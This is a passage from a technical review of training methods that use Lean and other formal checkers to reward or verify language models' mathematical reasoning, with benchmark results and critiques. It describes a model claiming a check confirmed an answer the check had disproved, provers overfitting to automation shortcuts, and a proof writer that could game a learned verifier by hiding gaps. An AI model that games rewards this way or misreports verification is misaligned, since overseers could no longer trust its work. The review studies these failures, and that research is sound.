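Cao and colleagues say their second stage penalizes logical errors in intermediate steps, and their title refers to a bonus from verification, but the reward formula includes neither. An answer in the right format starts with 1 point. A right final answer adds 3, minus a small penalty if its length differs from the reference, and a wrong one subtracts 3. The formula does not use the solver's verdicts, so a solution in which the solver disproved every step still earns about 4 points if its final answer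 is right, the same as a solution with no errors. A check can affect the reward only if the model uses the result to reach a better answer.

The reward even discourages frequent checking. In Cao and colleagues' pseudocode, an answer with four to six solver calls gets −6, while a wrong answer with three or fewer gets −2. Their text describes a milder penalty of half a point for each extra call. Over the first 40 of 120 updates, the average number of calls per answer fell from 2.3 to 1.9. They interpret this as greater efficiency, but the penalty may have taught the model to check less, and the number of calls is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

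An example from Cao and colleagues shows why a formal check may have little effect when the reward does not depend on its verdict. The problem is to find the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27 = 8 + 9 + 10. An early version of the model had to run a formal check after every step. It settled on 81, which is not a cube, and wrote a confused program whose output was "disproved". The model then wrote that closer inspection had confirmed 81. Cao and colleagues responded by making the checks optional, and scores on mathematics problems improved.

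To compare this with ordinary prose reasoning, they trained models on the same data without the formal parts. After imitation and reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model with checks averaged 51.9% over six benchmarks, and the one without averaged 37.0%. On MATH-500, the scores were 78.6% and 54.4%. But the model with checks could run programs during the test, including ones that calculate the answer. Most of its lead was also already there after imitation, when the averages were 49.8% and 36.3%. Reinforcement learning added about 2 points with checks and less than 1 without.

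These scores, like those in the JURY-RL experiments, depend only on final answers. One would have to grade the prose between the solver calls to learn anything about rigor. Removing the interpreter for that test would also show whether the model reasons more carefully by itself or has learned to depend on the tool.

### RLVF-Lean: a reward from Lean, mostly proposed

*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) comes closest to proposing a Lean reward for each step of written reasoning. Its problems consist of facts, if-then rules and yes-or-no questions. Bao, Fu and Witbrock remove a rule or add a fact that contradicts the others, and find that many models do not notice the missing rule or the contradiction. Given that A implies B, that A is true and that B is false, GPT-4o often noted the contradiction and then concluded B anyway. It gave the intended answer on 56.0% of such questions.

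The method behind their main results does not use Lean. A simple program works out every conclusion that the rules allow, and the model's reward depends only on its final yes or no, which earns 1 if it agrees with the program and −1 if it disagrees. In an earlier stage, the model also learns to begin each solution by checking the facts for contradictions. Models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters trained this way answered every held-out question correctly on basic problems, problems with a missing rule and problems with a contradiction. All the problems come from one template, and Bao and colleagues did not grade the written steps.

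RLVF-Lean is their proposed extension. A translator would turn the model's written steps into Lean tactics, and the model would earn 1 whenever the kernel accepts the proof so far, −1 when a tactic fails or introduces an inconsistency, and 0 while the proof is incomplete. They ran two tests of the Lean component:

- They wrote eight reasoning traces by hand for an example about Socrates. Lean's verdict was right on all eight and took about 0.36 seconds for each.
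- They used a fixed set of translation rules to turn 187 benchmark questions into Lean theorems, then compared Lean's verdicts with the benchmark's labels.

Neither test involves training, and the proofs in the second came from the translation program, not a language model. Bao and colleagues write at one point that their current pipeline already uses Lean for step rewards on true statements. The Lean results they report alongside that sentence are the agreement rates from these two tests, and they attribute their trained models' gains to the simple logic program.

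The second test exposed a problem for any reward of this kind. Lean proved 104 of the 105 statements labeled true, but disproved only 30 of the 82 labeled false. The benchmark labels a statement false if the premises do not imply it, whereas Lean needs a proof that it is false. Among the problems with a missing rule, Lean confirmed none of the 20 false labels, because removing a rule leaves a statement unproven without making it false. A reward that relied on Lean alone would penalize a model for correctly answering that the conclusion does not follow. Bao and colleagues suggest keeping the simple program for those cases and using Lean only for true statements.

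Contradictory premises cause the opposite error because Lean can accept any step that uses a contradiction, as with the impossible assumption in the 3ˣ = 5 example. In the problems with a contradiction, Lean proved all 12 statements that the original rules supported, although the benchmark's intended response was to stop and answer no. Step rewards from Lean would therefore encourage the model to continue reasoning when it should have identified the contradiction and stopped, unless the developer also checks the premises for consistency.

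## Verifiers trained on step labels from Lean

PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 can check every step because their models write records that a solver can read. Ordinary mathematical prose has no such records, and translating each sentence during training exposes the reward to translator and prover errors. A less direct method uses Lean before the proof writer's training starts. Lean labels the steps in many written proofs, and a verifier model learns from those labels to find errors in prose. The verifier can then grade the proof writer. Because it reads the prose directly, no translator can silently correct a false step and no prover can fill a gap. But its grades are only as good as what it has learned, and Lean's kernel does not guarantee them.

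### From failed Lean commands to labeled sentences

For their corpus LeanPRM, released in October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues started from about 17,800 existing Lean theorem statements. Claude Sonnet 5, or Claude Opus 4.8 for an earlier subset, made one attempt to prove each, pairing sentences with Lean commands. The researchers gave the model no feedback from Lean, which would have let it repair the mistakes that the verifier has to learn from. They also didn't ask for wrong proofs, so each error comes from a genuine attempt.

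In one attempt, the model had to prove that for every exponent k ≥ 2 and every bound N, some n larger than N divides the sum of the k-th powers of its divisors. It proposed n = 1, which cannot exceed an arbitrary N, and the Lean command for that claim failed at step 4. The first three sentences got the label "correct" and the last two "incorrect", even though the fifth correctly states that 1 divides 1. An "incorrect" label after the first failure therefore means only that the proof has already failed.

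A Lean command can also fail when the mathematics is correct. Another attempt proves that 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1 whenever d divides n, using the fact that x − y divides xᵏ − yᵏ. The argument is sound, but the Lean line cites the library lemma in a form that the installed version does not accept. The second model screens out such cases. It may fix a syntax error once, and the fixed proof is kept only if it compiles. Otherwise, the model assigns the failure to one of ten classes, six for mathematical errors and four for formalization errors. It put this failure in a formalization class, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues dropped every attempt in those four classes.

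Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ended up with 10,634 proofs and 152,005 labeled steps, about 14 per proof. In 6,370 of the proofs every step is labeled "correct", and the other 4,264 contain an error. Most of the flawed proofs come from one collection of problems and most of the sound ones from another, so a verifier could have learned to guess the verdict from the type of problem. To prevent this, they repeated examples during training until each collection had as many flawed proofs as sound ones.

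The main weakness of step checks in mathematics is that a strong prover can supply a reason that the text lacks. This design limits that weakness because the model writes each Lean command together with its sentence, and no outside prover fills gaps afterwards. The instructions also forbid hiding the main argument in one automated command. The remaining risk is that the model pairs a vague sentence with a careful command.

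### A reward for finding the first error

The verifier sees the theorem and the numbered sentences but no Lean. It reasons in words, labels each step, and gives a verdict on the whole proof. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues train it with GRPO on this reward:

r = 0.7 · R_step + 0.3 · [verdict right]

The bracket is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a proof with an error, R_step is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a sound proof, R_step is 1 if the verifier labels every step correct and 0 otherwise. Because the two shares are multiplied, a verifier that gives every step of a partly correct proof the same label gets a step reward of 0.

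Their worked example is a six-step proof in which step 5 asserts without justification that conjugation by y fixes x, so steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 6 correctly labels all four correct steps and one of the two incorrect steps, so R_step is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Its verdict is right, so the reward is 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65.

If the verifier flags step 4 as well as steps 5 and 6, it labels three of the four correct steps and both incorrect ones correctly, and the reward is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 0.825. Flagging one step too early therefore lowers the reward less than flagging one step too late, and this holds whenever more than half of the steps come before the first error. The reward may train the verifier to place the error early when it judges a proof likely to be wrong.

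### Results at equal training

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 500 updates each. They trained the first on LeanPRM and the second on PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 step labels that human annotators gave to solutions of problems with short answers. They trained the third to solve 19,200 problems with a final-answer reward, to test whether learning to solve problems also improves verification.

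The table gives percentages averaged over three evaluation runs. On LeanPRM's own benchmark of 200 held-out proofs, the score is the share of proofs in which the verifier labels every step correctly. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench use balanced accuracy on whole proofs. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions. PRMBench is built around particular kinds of error, and its score is the share of cases in which the verifier finds the first error.

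| Training of Qwen3-4B | LeanPRM's own benchmark | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Solving problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Human step labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Lean step labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |

Verifiers trained on Lean labels beat those trained on human labels on four of the five benchmarks. The 14.4-point lead on LeanPRM's own benchmark is the least informative, because those proofs come from the same pipeline and the same Claude models as the training data. The leads of 9.7 points on Hard2Verify and 9.4 on IMO-GradingBench are better evidence, because other models wrote those proofs and people graded them.

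The gains over the untrained model are harder to interpret. A judge that accepts everything gets 50% on Hard2Verify, so the untrained model probably scored only 37.1% because answers in the wrong format count as errors. If so, some of the 36-point improvement comes from learning the required format. Both trained verifiers practiced that format, so the comparison between them is fairer. The three evaluation runs all sample from the same trained model, so the chance variation between training runs is unknown.

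Training to solve problems did not make the solver better at noticing bad steps in someone else's proof. Its accuracy on its own validation problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it scored the same as the untrained model on LeanPRM's benchmark and slightly lower on the other four. These benchmarks do not test whether the solver's own written steps improved.

Larger models did not gain much more. After training on Lean labels, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.0% on LeanPRM's benchmark, almost the same as the 4-billion-parameter model, and its scores on ProcessBench and PRMBench changed by no more than half a point.

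#### The loss on ProcessBench

On ProcessBench, the verifier trained on human labels scored 8.1 points higher than the one trained on Lean labels, which barely improved on its untrained score. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that PRM800K contains the same kind of short solution as ProcessBench, but they attribute most of the gap to the Lean labels' stricter treatment of true but unjustified steps.

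A longer training run gives some evidence for this. The verifier flagged a step before the one the annotators had marked 158 times at the first of three successive points in the run, 236 times at the second and 379 at the third. But the training data changed between the first two points, and the asymmetry in the reward could also produce early flags. Reading the flagged steps would help settle the question. If most of them lack a justification, the verifier is stricter about gaps than the annotators were, as a reward for rigor needs to be, but if most of them are fine, training on Lean labels has made the verifier reject sound work.

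#### Picking the best of several proofs

IMO-GradingBench has about 33 graded proofs for each of its 30 problems, so it can also show whether a verifier picks out good proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues drew 16 proofs of one problem, picked one at random from those the verifier accepted, and looked up its human grade. With the verifier trained on Lean labels, the chosen proof was fully correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice, a difference of about one problem in 30. The verifier trained on human labels reached 33.2%, hardly better than chance, because it accepted about 79% of all the proofs.

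The 3.5-point gain is smaller than the verifier's balanced accuracy would suggest. With 66.4% balanced accuracy and 30% of all proofs correct, at least 39% of the proofs it accepts should be correct, which is 9 points above the base rate. One possible reason is that the verifier accepts more proofs of easy problems, where more proofs are correct, and is less able to tell apart two proofs of the same problem. Problems with no correct proof also reduce the gain, since the verifier has no correct proof to choose.

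The result on proofs of the same problem matters more for a training reward, because a verifier that only recognizes easy problems gives GRPO no useful signal.

### How often the labels are wrong

Lean checks whether a command compiles, but a label on prose also depends on the second model. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5 audit 100 proofs without seeing their labels. The proofs came from the pool before formalization failures were removed, and the auditor gave a usable answer for 99. It disputed one of the 52 proofs that the pipeline had labeled correct. It found an error in 27 of the 47 labeled incorrect and none in the other 20.

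They then gave the auditor 30 flagged steps from each of six error classes. In each of the four formalization classes, it judged between 23 and 28 of the steps sound, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed those classes. It judged 13 of 30 sound in each of the other two, invalid inequality bounds and unjustified assumptions. These are the two largest mathematical classes and make up roughly half of the flawed proofs that remained. If the audit is right, more than a fifth of the proofs that LeanPRM marks as flawed have a first flagged step that is sound, before counting mistakes in the classes that nobody audited.

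The longer-trained verifier's results suggest, however, that Lean's labels contain information that model judges lack. On the 26 benchmark proofs that all four commercial models mislabeled, it labeled every step correctly 29.5% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the untrained model and 11.5% for the one trained on human labels. But the pipeline's own conventions and mistakes would also matter most in these cases, and a verifier trained on the pipeline's labels learns those too. One of the proofs it labeled "right" is that of the theorem about 1985 numbers, where many referees would agree with the commercial models.

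The reverse cases show a more basic limit, that training a small model on Lean's verdicts does not give it Lean's ability to do algebra. In the inequality proof whose long identity has one wrong coefficient, all four commercial models caught the error, but the Lean-trained verifier accepted the proof. Lean finds such an error at once by expanding both sides.

Two smaller faults remain in the data. First, the Lean versions of 605 proofs contain `sorry`, the equivalent `admit`, or a command that relies on compiled code. Only one training proof labeled correct contains an explicit `sorry`, but in a flawed proof, a sentence paired with `sorry` before the first failure would still get the label "correct". Second, the wording of some flawed sentences reveals that they are flawed. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed proofs whose failing step uses words such as "unjustified" or "does not follow",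 but the data still includes the sentence about n = 1, whose wording identifies it as the "weak point" of the construction.

They also note that the errors all come from Claude models and may cover a narrower range than a verifier will encounter. The study lacks a control verifier trained on the same proofs with labels from a model judge. This control matters because the commercial judges do better than the Lean-trained verifier on both sets of human-graded proofs, by at least 8 points on Hard2Verify and 14 on IMO-GradingBench. A developer could have one of those judges label the 10,634 proofs instead. Until someone trains a verifier on those labels, we won't know whether Lean was needed.

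### FoVer: labels on formal solutions

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already used formal tools to label steps, but in solutions written entirely in formal notation. Its dataset, FoVer-40K, has 20,000 steps from logic problems, checked by Z3, and 20,000 from formal proofs of grade-school word problems, checked by Isabelle. Half of the steps are wrong. The verifier learns to write "correct" or "incorrect" after each step and is then tested on finding errors in prose.

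The logic labels record whether a step follows from what it cites. Suppose the premises are A, "A implies B" and "B implies C". A solution first derives B, then claims C from B and "A implies B". Z3 rejects the last step because it cites the wrong rule. A prover given all the premises would have accepted it, since C does follow from them. For the Isabelle proofs, Kamoi and colleagues replaced every step except the one they were checking with `sorry`. Each step gets its own label on the assumption that the others hold, whereas in LeanPRM one error spoils all the labels after it.

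Training on these formal labels improved the detection of errors in prose. On ProcessBench, Kamoi and colleagues measured the chance that a verifier scores a random correct step above a random incorrect one. That chance rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

LeanPRM's verifier did poorly on the same benchmark, but the two results use different measures. Kamoi and colleagues' measure depends on how a verifier ranks steps, so scoring every step a little too low doesn't hurt the result. That strictness does hurt a verifier that, like LeanPRM's, has to commit to a label.

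The gains were much smaller when the verifier had to choose among seven solutions to a problem. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% with Qwen, though accuracy fell on some of them. On tasks far from the training data, such as tracking shuffled objects, Llama gained 6 points and Qwen gained 1. All these tasks have checkable answers, and Kamoi and colleagues did not test written proofs of theorems.

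Training on formal labels can also make a verifier too strict. One problem is to find the integer x that satisfies 3/5 < x/7 < 7/9. The solution correctly derives an upper bound of 245/45 for x and writes it as 5.44. Training lowered the verifier's score for that step from 1.00 to 0.68, apparently because the exact value is 5.444…. The rounding can't change the answer, and a referee would ignore it.

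Kamoi and colleagues attribute the transfer to the verifier's output, which is one word whether it reads formulas or prose. Training on formulas therefore hardly changes how it responds, whereas a model that learns to write formal reasoning has to change its whole output. They contrast their result with earlier work in which models trained to write formal-logic proofs showed limited gains in general reasoning until the researchers turned the proofs into prose and changed the training method. The comparison is between different experiments, but it suggests that skill in checking proofs may carry over from formal to written mathematics more easily than skill in writing them.

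### Lean checks at answer time

Some systems use Lean to check prose while a model is answering questions, without changing the model. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) samples five solutions to a problem and splits each into steps. GPT-4o turns a step into a Lean statement. If the step transforms an inequality, for example, the original inequality is the premise and the transformed one is the goal. A prover then makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement. Every step ends in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved.

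A very small neural network takes the sequence of states as input and predicts whether the final answer is right. Liu and colleagues combine its score with that of an ordinary learned verifier to choose the best solution. For Llama 3.1 on MATH-500, a single attempt was right 49.1% of the time. Choosing by the Lean states alone gave 55.1%, the ordinary verifier alone 58.1%, and the combination 60.0%.

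The small network does not take the prose as input, and its training labels come from final answers, so a solution with an unproved step can still get a high score if such solutions usually reach the correct answer. Liu and colleagues note that their system could also serve as a reward during training, but they name the computation it requires as an obstacle. Each step needed about one translation and seven proof attempts on average. They estimate that the system makes four to eight times as many model calls as an ordinary verifier.

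*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks steps while the solution is still being written. It instructs the reasoning model to pause at each critical step and send it to a translator, which restates it in Lean. A model turns the Lean statement back into words and compares it with the original step, and then a prover tries to prove both the statement and its negation. The reasoning model receives the result (proved, refuted or neither) and continues. Proved steps go into a memory, and later checks can use them as assumptions.

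With DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME rose from 50.0% to 70.0%, or six problems. On the easier MATH-500 it rose from 95.8% to 98.4%. Ospanov and colleagues also had people check translations of individual steps, and they judged 86% faithful on MATH-500 and 80% on the AIME. The prover found proofs for 87% and 76% of the formalized steps, respectively. These rates are far higher than those for whole problems, where Bourigault and colleagues obtained a faithful proof for only one in eight competition-style problems. Single steps are evidently much easier to translate and prove, which favors checking steps over whole problems in a reward too.

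Neither group graded the written reasoning. A model warned about a false step can replace that step, so its final text may well contain fewer false claims. But the warning doesn't change the model's weights, so without the tool it will write as it did before.

### Using the verifier to reward a proof writer

None of these experiments used the trained verifier to reward a model that writes proofs, which is the last step of the indirect route. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues leave that step to future work, and Kamoi and colleagues used their verifier only to score existing solutions. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* uses Lean's verdicts on single steps as rewards, but the model it trains writes Lean, so it needs no verifier for prose. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a learned verifier that can reward natural-language proofs, but that verifier was trained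 on mathematicians' scores. *ProofVerifier* (2026) also takes its labels from a human-audited corpus.

The scores on IMO-GradingBench roughly indicate how strong the reward would be. A balanced accuracy of 66.4% corresponds to s − g = 2 × 0.664 − 1, or about 0.33. The same formula gives 0.14 for the verifier trained on human labels and 0.71 for Claude Fable 5.1. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, training at 0.33 would take about three times as long as with a perfect check. If the verifier is worse at comparing proofs of the same problem, as the best-of-16 result suggests, the true value of s − g for GRPO is lower.

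A writer could also learn to exploit the verifier's errors. It might assert a long identity instead of deriving it, because the verifier can't do the algebra and a derivation would give the verifier more steps to mark wrong.

Sentences in which the writer admits a weakness in the proof could do similar damage. A verifier trained on examples like the n = 1 proof may treat hesitation as a sign of error. A writer could then raise its reward by deleting the admission without fixing the gap, which would leave a human reader worse off.

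A developer could reduce both problems by updating the verifier as the writer changes. The writer would occasionally pair its new proofs with Lean commands, Lean would label them, and the verifier would train on the writer's current mistakes instead of Claude's old ones. This would bring Lean back into the training loop with much less computation than checking every proof. It would work only if the writer can also produce competent Lean, because otherwise most failures would come from the formalization.

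## Training reports of models that write Lean proofs

The most direct way to use Lean in training is to have a model write Lean proofs and reward it when Lean accepts them. Provers trained this way have improved quickly. On miniF2F, a standard set of high-school and competition problems stated in Lean, Lin and colleagues list 46.1% for DeepSeek's first prover, from 2024. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, cite 99.6% for Seed-Prover, which ByteDance released in 2025. If skill at formal proof carries over to prose, these models are a good place to look for the effect. But the scores count only theorems proved in Lean, so a model could raise its score without getting better at writing proofs in prose.

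### What earned the reward

The miniF2F test set has 244 problems, so each problem accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the score. Developers usually count a problem as solved if Lean accepts at least one of a fixed number of attempts, such as 32.

The table describes five provers. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's AlphaProof in a 2026 *Nature* article, and NanoProof is a small open prover from October 2026 that largely follows AlphaProof's design. The table's descriptions of these two and of Goedel-Prover-V2, the successor to the prover of Lin and colleagues, come from Kripner and Straka. Its descriptions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover come from *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and AlphaProof's olympiad score comes from Jiang and colleagues.

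| Prover | What earned the reward | Role of prose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | A complete Lean proof, with more for a shorter one | None in the output, which is Lean tactics | 28 of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, together with a geometry solver |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Lean accepting the whole proof | Reasoning that splits the theorem into subgoals | miniF2F, 75.6% in 32 attempts (7-billion-parameter version) |
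| Kimina-Prover | Lean accepting the whole proof | Informal steps alternating with pieces of Lean | miniF2F, 63.1% in 32 attempts (7-billion-parameter version) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Lean accepting the whole proof | Reasoning before the proof | miniF2F, 88.1% in 32 attempts |
| NanoProof | A complete Lean proof, with more for a shorter one | None in the output, which is Lean tactics | miniF2F, 50.8% in 16 attempts |

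Every score in the last column is for Lean proofs. This includes the olympiad result, since experts translated the problems into formal language before AlphaProof attempted them.

AlphaProof and NanoProof do not write natural-language proofs, so there are none for their training to improve. NanoProof reads the open goals, proposes a tactic, and searches separately for a proof of each new goal that the tactic creates. Its reward is −d, where the depth d is the number of tactics along the longest branch of the finished proof. For example, if a proof by induction starts with one tactic, then needs two for the base case and five for the inductive step, its depth is 6 and its reward is −6.

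This reward favors short proofs, which are not always the most explanatory. For the theorem that 6 divides n³ − n, checking six remainders takes one or two tactics. The factoring argument would explain more, but it would probably need more tactics and receive a lower reward. Kripner and Straka also delete redundant tactics from finished proofs before training on them, which shortened 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic. If this training affected a model's natural-language proofs, it might make them more concise, but it would not lead the model to justify more of its steps.

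The other three provers write prose before or between pieces of Lean, so the reward can affect their prose indirectly. How weak that effect may be is clear from a problem that Ji and colleagues print as a sample prompt:

11⁵ − 5·11⁴ + 10·11³ − 10·11² + 5·11 − 1 = 100000

A written proof would use the fact that the left side is the expansion of (11 − 1)⁵. In Lean, the command `norm_num` evaluates the powers and finishes the proof. A model could misquote the binomial theorem in its reasoning, call `norm_num`, and earn the same reward as a model that explained the identity correctly.

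### Leanabell-Prover-V2: gains from a second attempt

Ji and colleagues, at the video company Kuaishou, further trained the 7-billion-parameter versions of two existing provers, Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, to respond to Lean's error messages. The model reasons at length and writes a proof, which Lean checks. If the check fails, the error messages go back into the text and the model writes a corrected proof.

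To teach this pattern, they collected failed proofs and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, repair them using the error messages. They trained the provers to imitate about 7,000 examples built from these repairs and from proofs that had passed on the first attempt. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of medium difficulty, which the model had solved in one to four of eight attempts. Kimina-Prover had 3,800 such problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had 1,700. The reward depended mainly on whether Lean accepted the proof and partly on correct formatting. They trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, so the informal reasoning received the same credit as the Lean.

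With 128 attempts per problem, Kimina-Prover's miniF2F score rose from 67.2% to 70.4%, a gain of eight problems, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2's rose from 76.2% to 78.2%, a gain of five.

At 32 attempts, most of the gain came from the models correcting their proofs with Lean's feedback. The original Kimina-Prover solved 63.1% of the problems. The trained model solved 64.7% on its first proof in each attempt, and 68.4% when it could write a second. So about four extra problems came from better first proofs and nine from corrections. The original DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 75.6%. The trained model solved 75.4% on its first proofs and 76.6% with corrections.

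The second proof also gives the trained model more chances, since 32 attempts can now include up to 64 proofs. That does not explain the whole gain for Kimina-Prover, because the original model reached only 67.2% with 128 attempts. But it means that the training mostly taught the model to use Lean's error messages. This skill would be of little use when a person asks for a written proof, because the model would have no such messages to work from.

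Ji and colleagues also trained both provers with the same reward and algorithm but without feedback while they were answering. Kimina-Prover rose to 65.5%, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did not improve. The researchers think DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had already gained most of what it could from reinforcement learning. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score changed by less than a point, and on ProverBench, which mixes competition and textbook problems, it fell from 50.8% to 48.7% with 128 attempts. Kimina-Prover gained 6.4 points on ProofNet and 8.1 on ProverBench.

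None of this shows whether the informal reasoning improved. The model wrote reasoning before every proof, and the reward applied to that reasoning too, so the experiment produced the text needed to test transfer, but Ji and colleagues evaluated only the Lean. Graders could have compared the reasoning of the original Kimina-Prover with that of the trained model on the same problems. Even then, any improvement in the prose might come from copying Claude's explanations during the imitation stage.

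### Rewards for single tactics

A Lean proof usually contains many steps, and a reward for the whole proof gives no credit to the good steps when the proof fails. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (June 2026), Minsu Kim and Se-Young Yun test a reward that scores each tactic, using Lean's existing reports of which tactics produce errors.

Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the failing tactic and all later ones score −0.1. Kim and Yun subtract the group's average whole-proof reward from each score and add the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token usually names the command, so it largely determines what the step will try to do.

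Suppose Lean accepts two of eight proofs in a group. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433, so the ordinary advantage is 1.73 for an accepted proof and −0.58 for a rejected one. At the first token of a tactic, the totals are:

- 1.73 + (1 − 0.25) = 2.48 in an accepted proof
- −0.58 + (−0.05 − 0.25) = −0.88 for a tactic before the first error in a rejected proof
- −0.58 + (−0.1 − 0.25) = −0.93 for a tactic at or after the first error

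The update therefore discourages a valid tactic in a failed proof almost as strongly as the tactic that caused the failure. The added signal depends mostly on whether the whole proof succeeded and only slightly on which step failed.

Kim and Yun trained two provers with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 samples. STP-Lean improved more. With 64 attempts, the tactic reward raised its miniF2F score by 2.5 points, from 56.7% to 59.2%, while ordinary GRPO with a reward for the whole proof raised it by 1.2 points. The difference is about three problems. On ProofNet with 64 attempts, its score stayed at about 19.0% under the tactic reward. The other prover, a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, gained 0.6 points on miniF2F with the tactic reward and 0.2 with ordinary GRPO.

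They also tried giving all tactics in a rejected proof the same penalty. On miniF2F, this version scored 58.7% with 64 attempts, half a point below the main method, and 57.7% with 32 attempts, 0.6 points above it. On ProofNet, it scored about a point lower than the main method with either number of attempts. These results give little evidence that distinguishing valid steps from invalid ones is what helped on miniF2F.

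Kim and Yun point out that the models in this study write Lean without any prose, and they leave rewards for long informal reasoning to future work. The result therefore cannot show anything about written proofs. The most relevant evidence is an example from the 1960 International Mathematical Olympiad. The original prover tried to establish the bound x < 45/8 with one call to `nlinarith`, a command that searches for proofs of inequalities, and failed. The trained prover first set out the facts it had already proved and some intermediate results, then called `nlinarith` successfully. A writer who did the same in prose would leave fewer gaps, but this is one chosen example. The reward can also discourage such detail, because Lean had only 15 seconds to check each proof, and Kim and Yun suggest that shorter limits teach the model to write concise proofs.

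### Do provers learn careful habits even in Lean?

The argument for transfer assumes that a reward for valid Lean teaches a model to work carefully, but provers can also learn to find commands that finish the proof automatically. The versions of Goedel-Prover that Lin and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning exceeded 60% on miniF2F with 32 attempts. However, they found that these versions tended to overfit to "shortcuts" and gained less from additional attempts than the version trained only by imitation.

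In *FormalMATH*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 5,560 problems in Lean, ranging from high-school competitions to undergraduate courses. They took 100 failed proofs from each of five provers, including two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, one before and one after reinforcement learning with Lean. A language model classified the errors, and human experts corrected the labels. One failed proof can contain several kinds of error, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

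| Error in failed proofs | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished proof | 77% | 62% |
| Misuse of automatic tactics | 62% | 65% |
| Redundant assumptions | 18% | 34% |
| Trouble with complicated inequalities | 8% | 13% |

Unfinished proofs became less common, which is the change that would matter most if it carried over to prose. Misuse of automatic tactics did not decline. With samples of 100, differences of 15 points are probably real, but a change of 3 points could easily be chance. Both samples contain only failures, so the table cannot show how the model's successful proofs changed. The sets of failures also differ, because the trained version solves some problems that the earlier one could not.

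One failed proof shows what misuse of automation looks like. The problem is to prove, for positive a, b and c, that

1/(a³ + b³ + abc) + 1/(b³ + c³ + abc) + 1/(c³ + a³ + abc) ≤ 1/(abc)

A written proof starts from a³ + b³ ≥ ab(a + b). The first denominator is then at least ab(a + b + c), so the first fraction is at most c/(abc(a + b + c)). The other two fractions have matching bounds, and the bounds add up to 1/(abc). The prover instead cleared the denominators and called `nlinarith` on a polynomial inequality of degree nine, which was too complicated for the command.

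On an easier inequality, the same approach would have succeeded and earned full reward. A prover that works this way has not learned to find the intermediate inequality, so it has nothing useful to add to a written proof. The sketch that Yu and colleagues offer as the standard argument also has a gap, because bounding each fraction by 1/(abc) proves only that the sum is at most 3/(abc).

### Strong in prose, weak in Lean

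Models can also be better at prose proofs than at Lean proofs. Kung and colleagues compared the two on Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems that Lean experts translated by hand from an earlier prose benchmark. It has a Basic set and a harder Advanced set, with 30 problems in each. Gemini 2.5 Pro's prose proofs earned 55.2% of the points on the Basic set and 17.6% on the Advanced set. In Lean, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had 128 attempts at each problem and solved six Basic problems (20.0%) and one Advanced problem (3.3%).

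The comparison is imprecise because the models differ and only prose proofs can earn partial credit. Even so, the newer model did much worse in Lean with 128 attempts than its predecessor did in prose with one.

Kung and colleagues then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct written proof and asked it only to translate the proof into Lean. It still solved 20.0% of the Basic set and 3.3% of the Advanced set. Its average success per attempt stayed at 4.6% on the Basic set and rose from 0.2% to 0.8% on the Advanced set. They conclude that the obstacle was writing valid Lean rather than mathematical reasoning.

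That conclusion is convincing for the Basic set. The same model solved 36.6% of those problems when it could revise a single proof up to 20 times using Lean's error messages. Kung and colleagues built a system around the model, LEAP, that splits theorems into lemmas and reuses the ones it has proved. LEAP solved 83.3%. On the Advanced set, where the prose proofs earned only 17.6% of the points, the model probably also lacked many of the arguments.

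Specialized training did not close the gap. Goedel-Prover-V2, a 32-billion-parameter model that scores 88.1% on miniF2F, solved three of the 30 Basic problems and none of the Advanced ones in 128 attempts. Given one attempt and Lean's feedback, it solved two Basic problems. A high miniF2F score therefore poorly predicts whether a model can solve harder problems in Lean, and even less whether it can write natural-language proofs of them.

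### Giving provers a written solution

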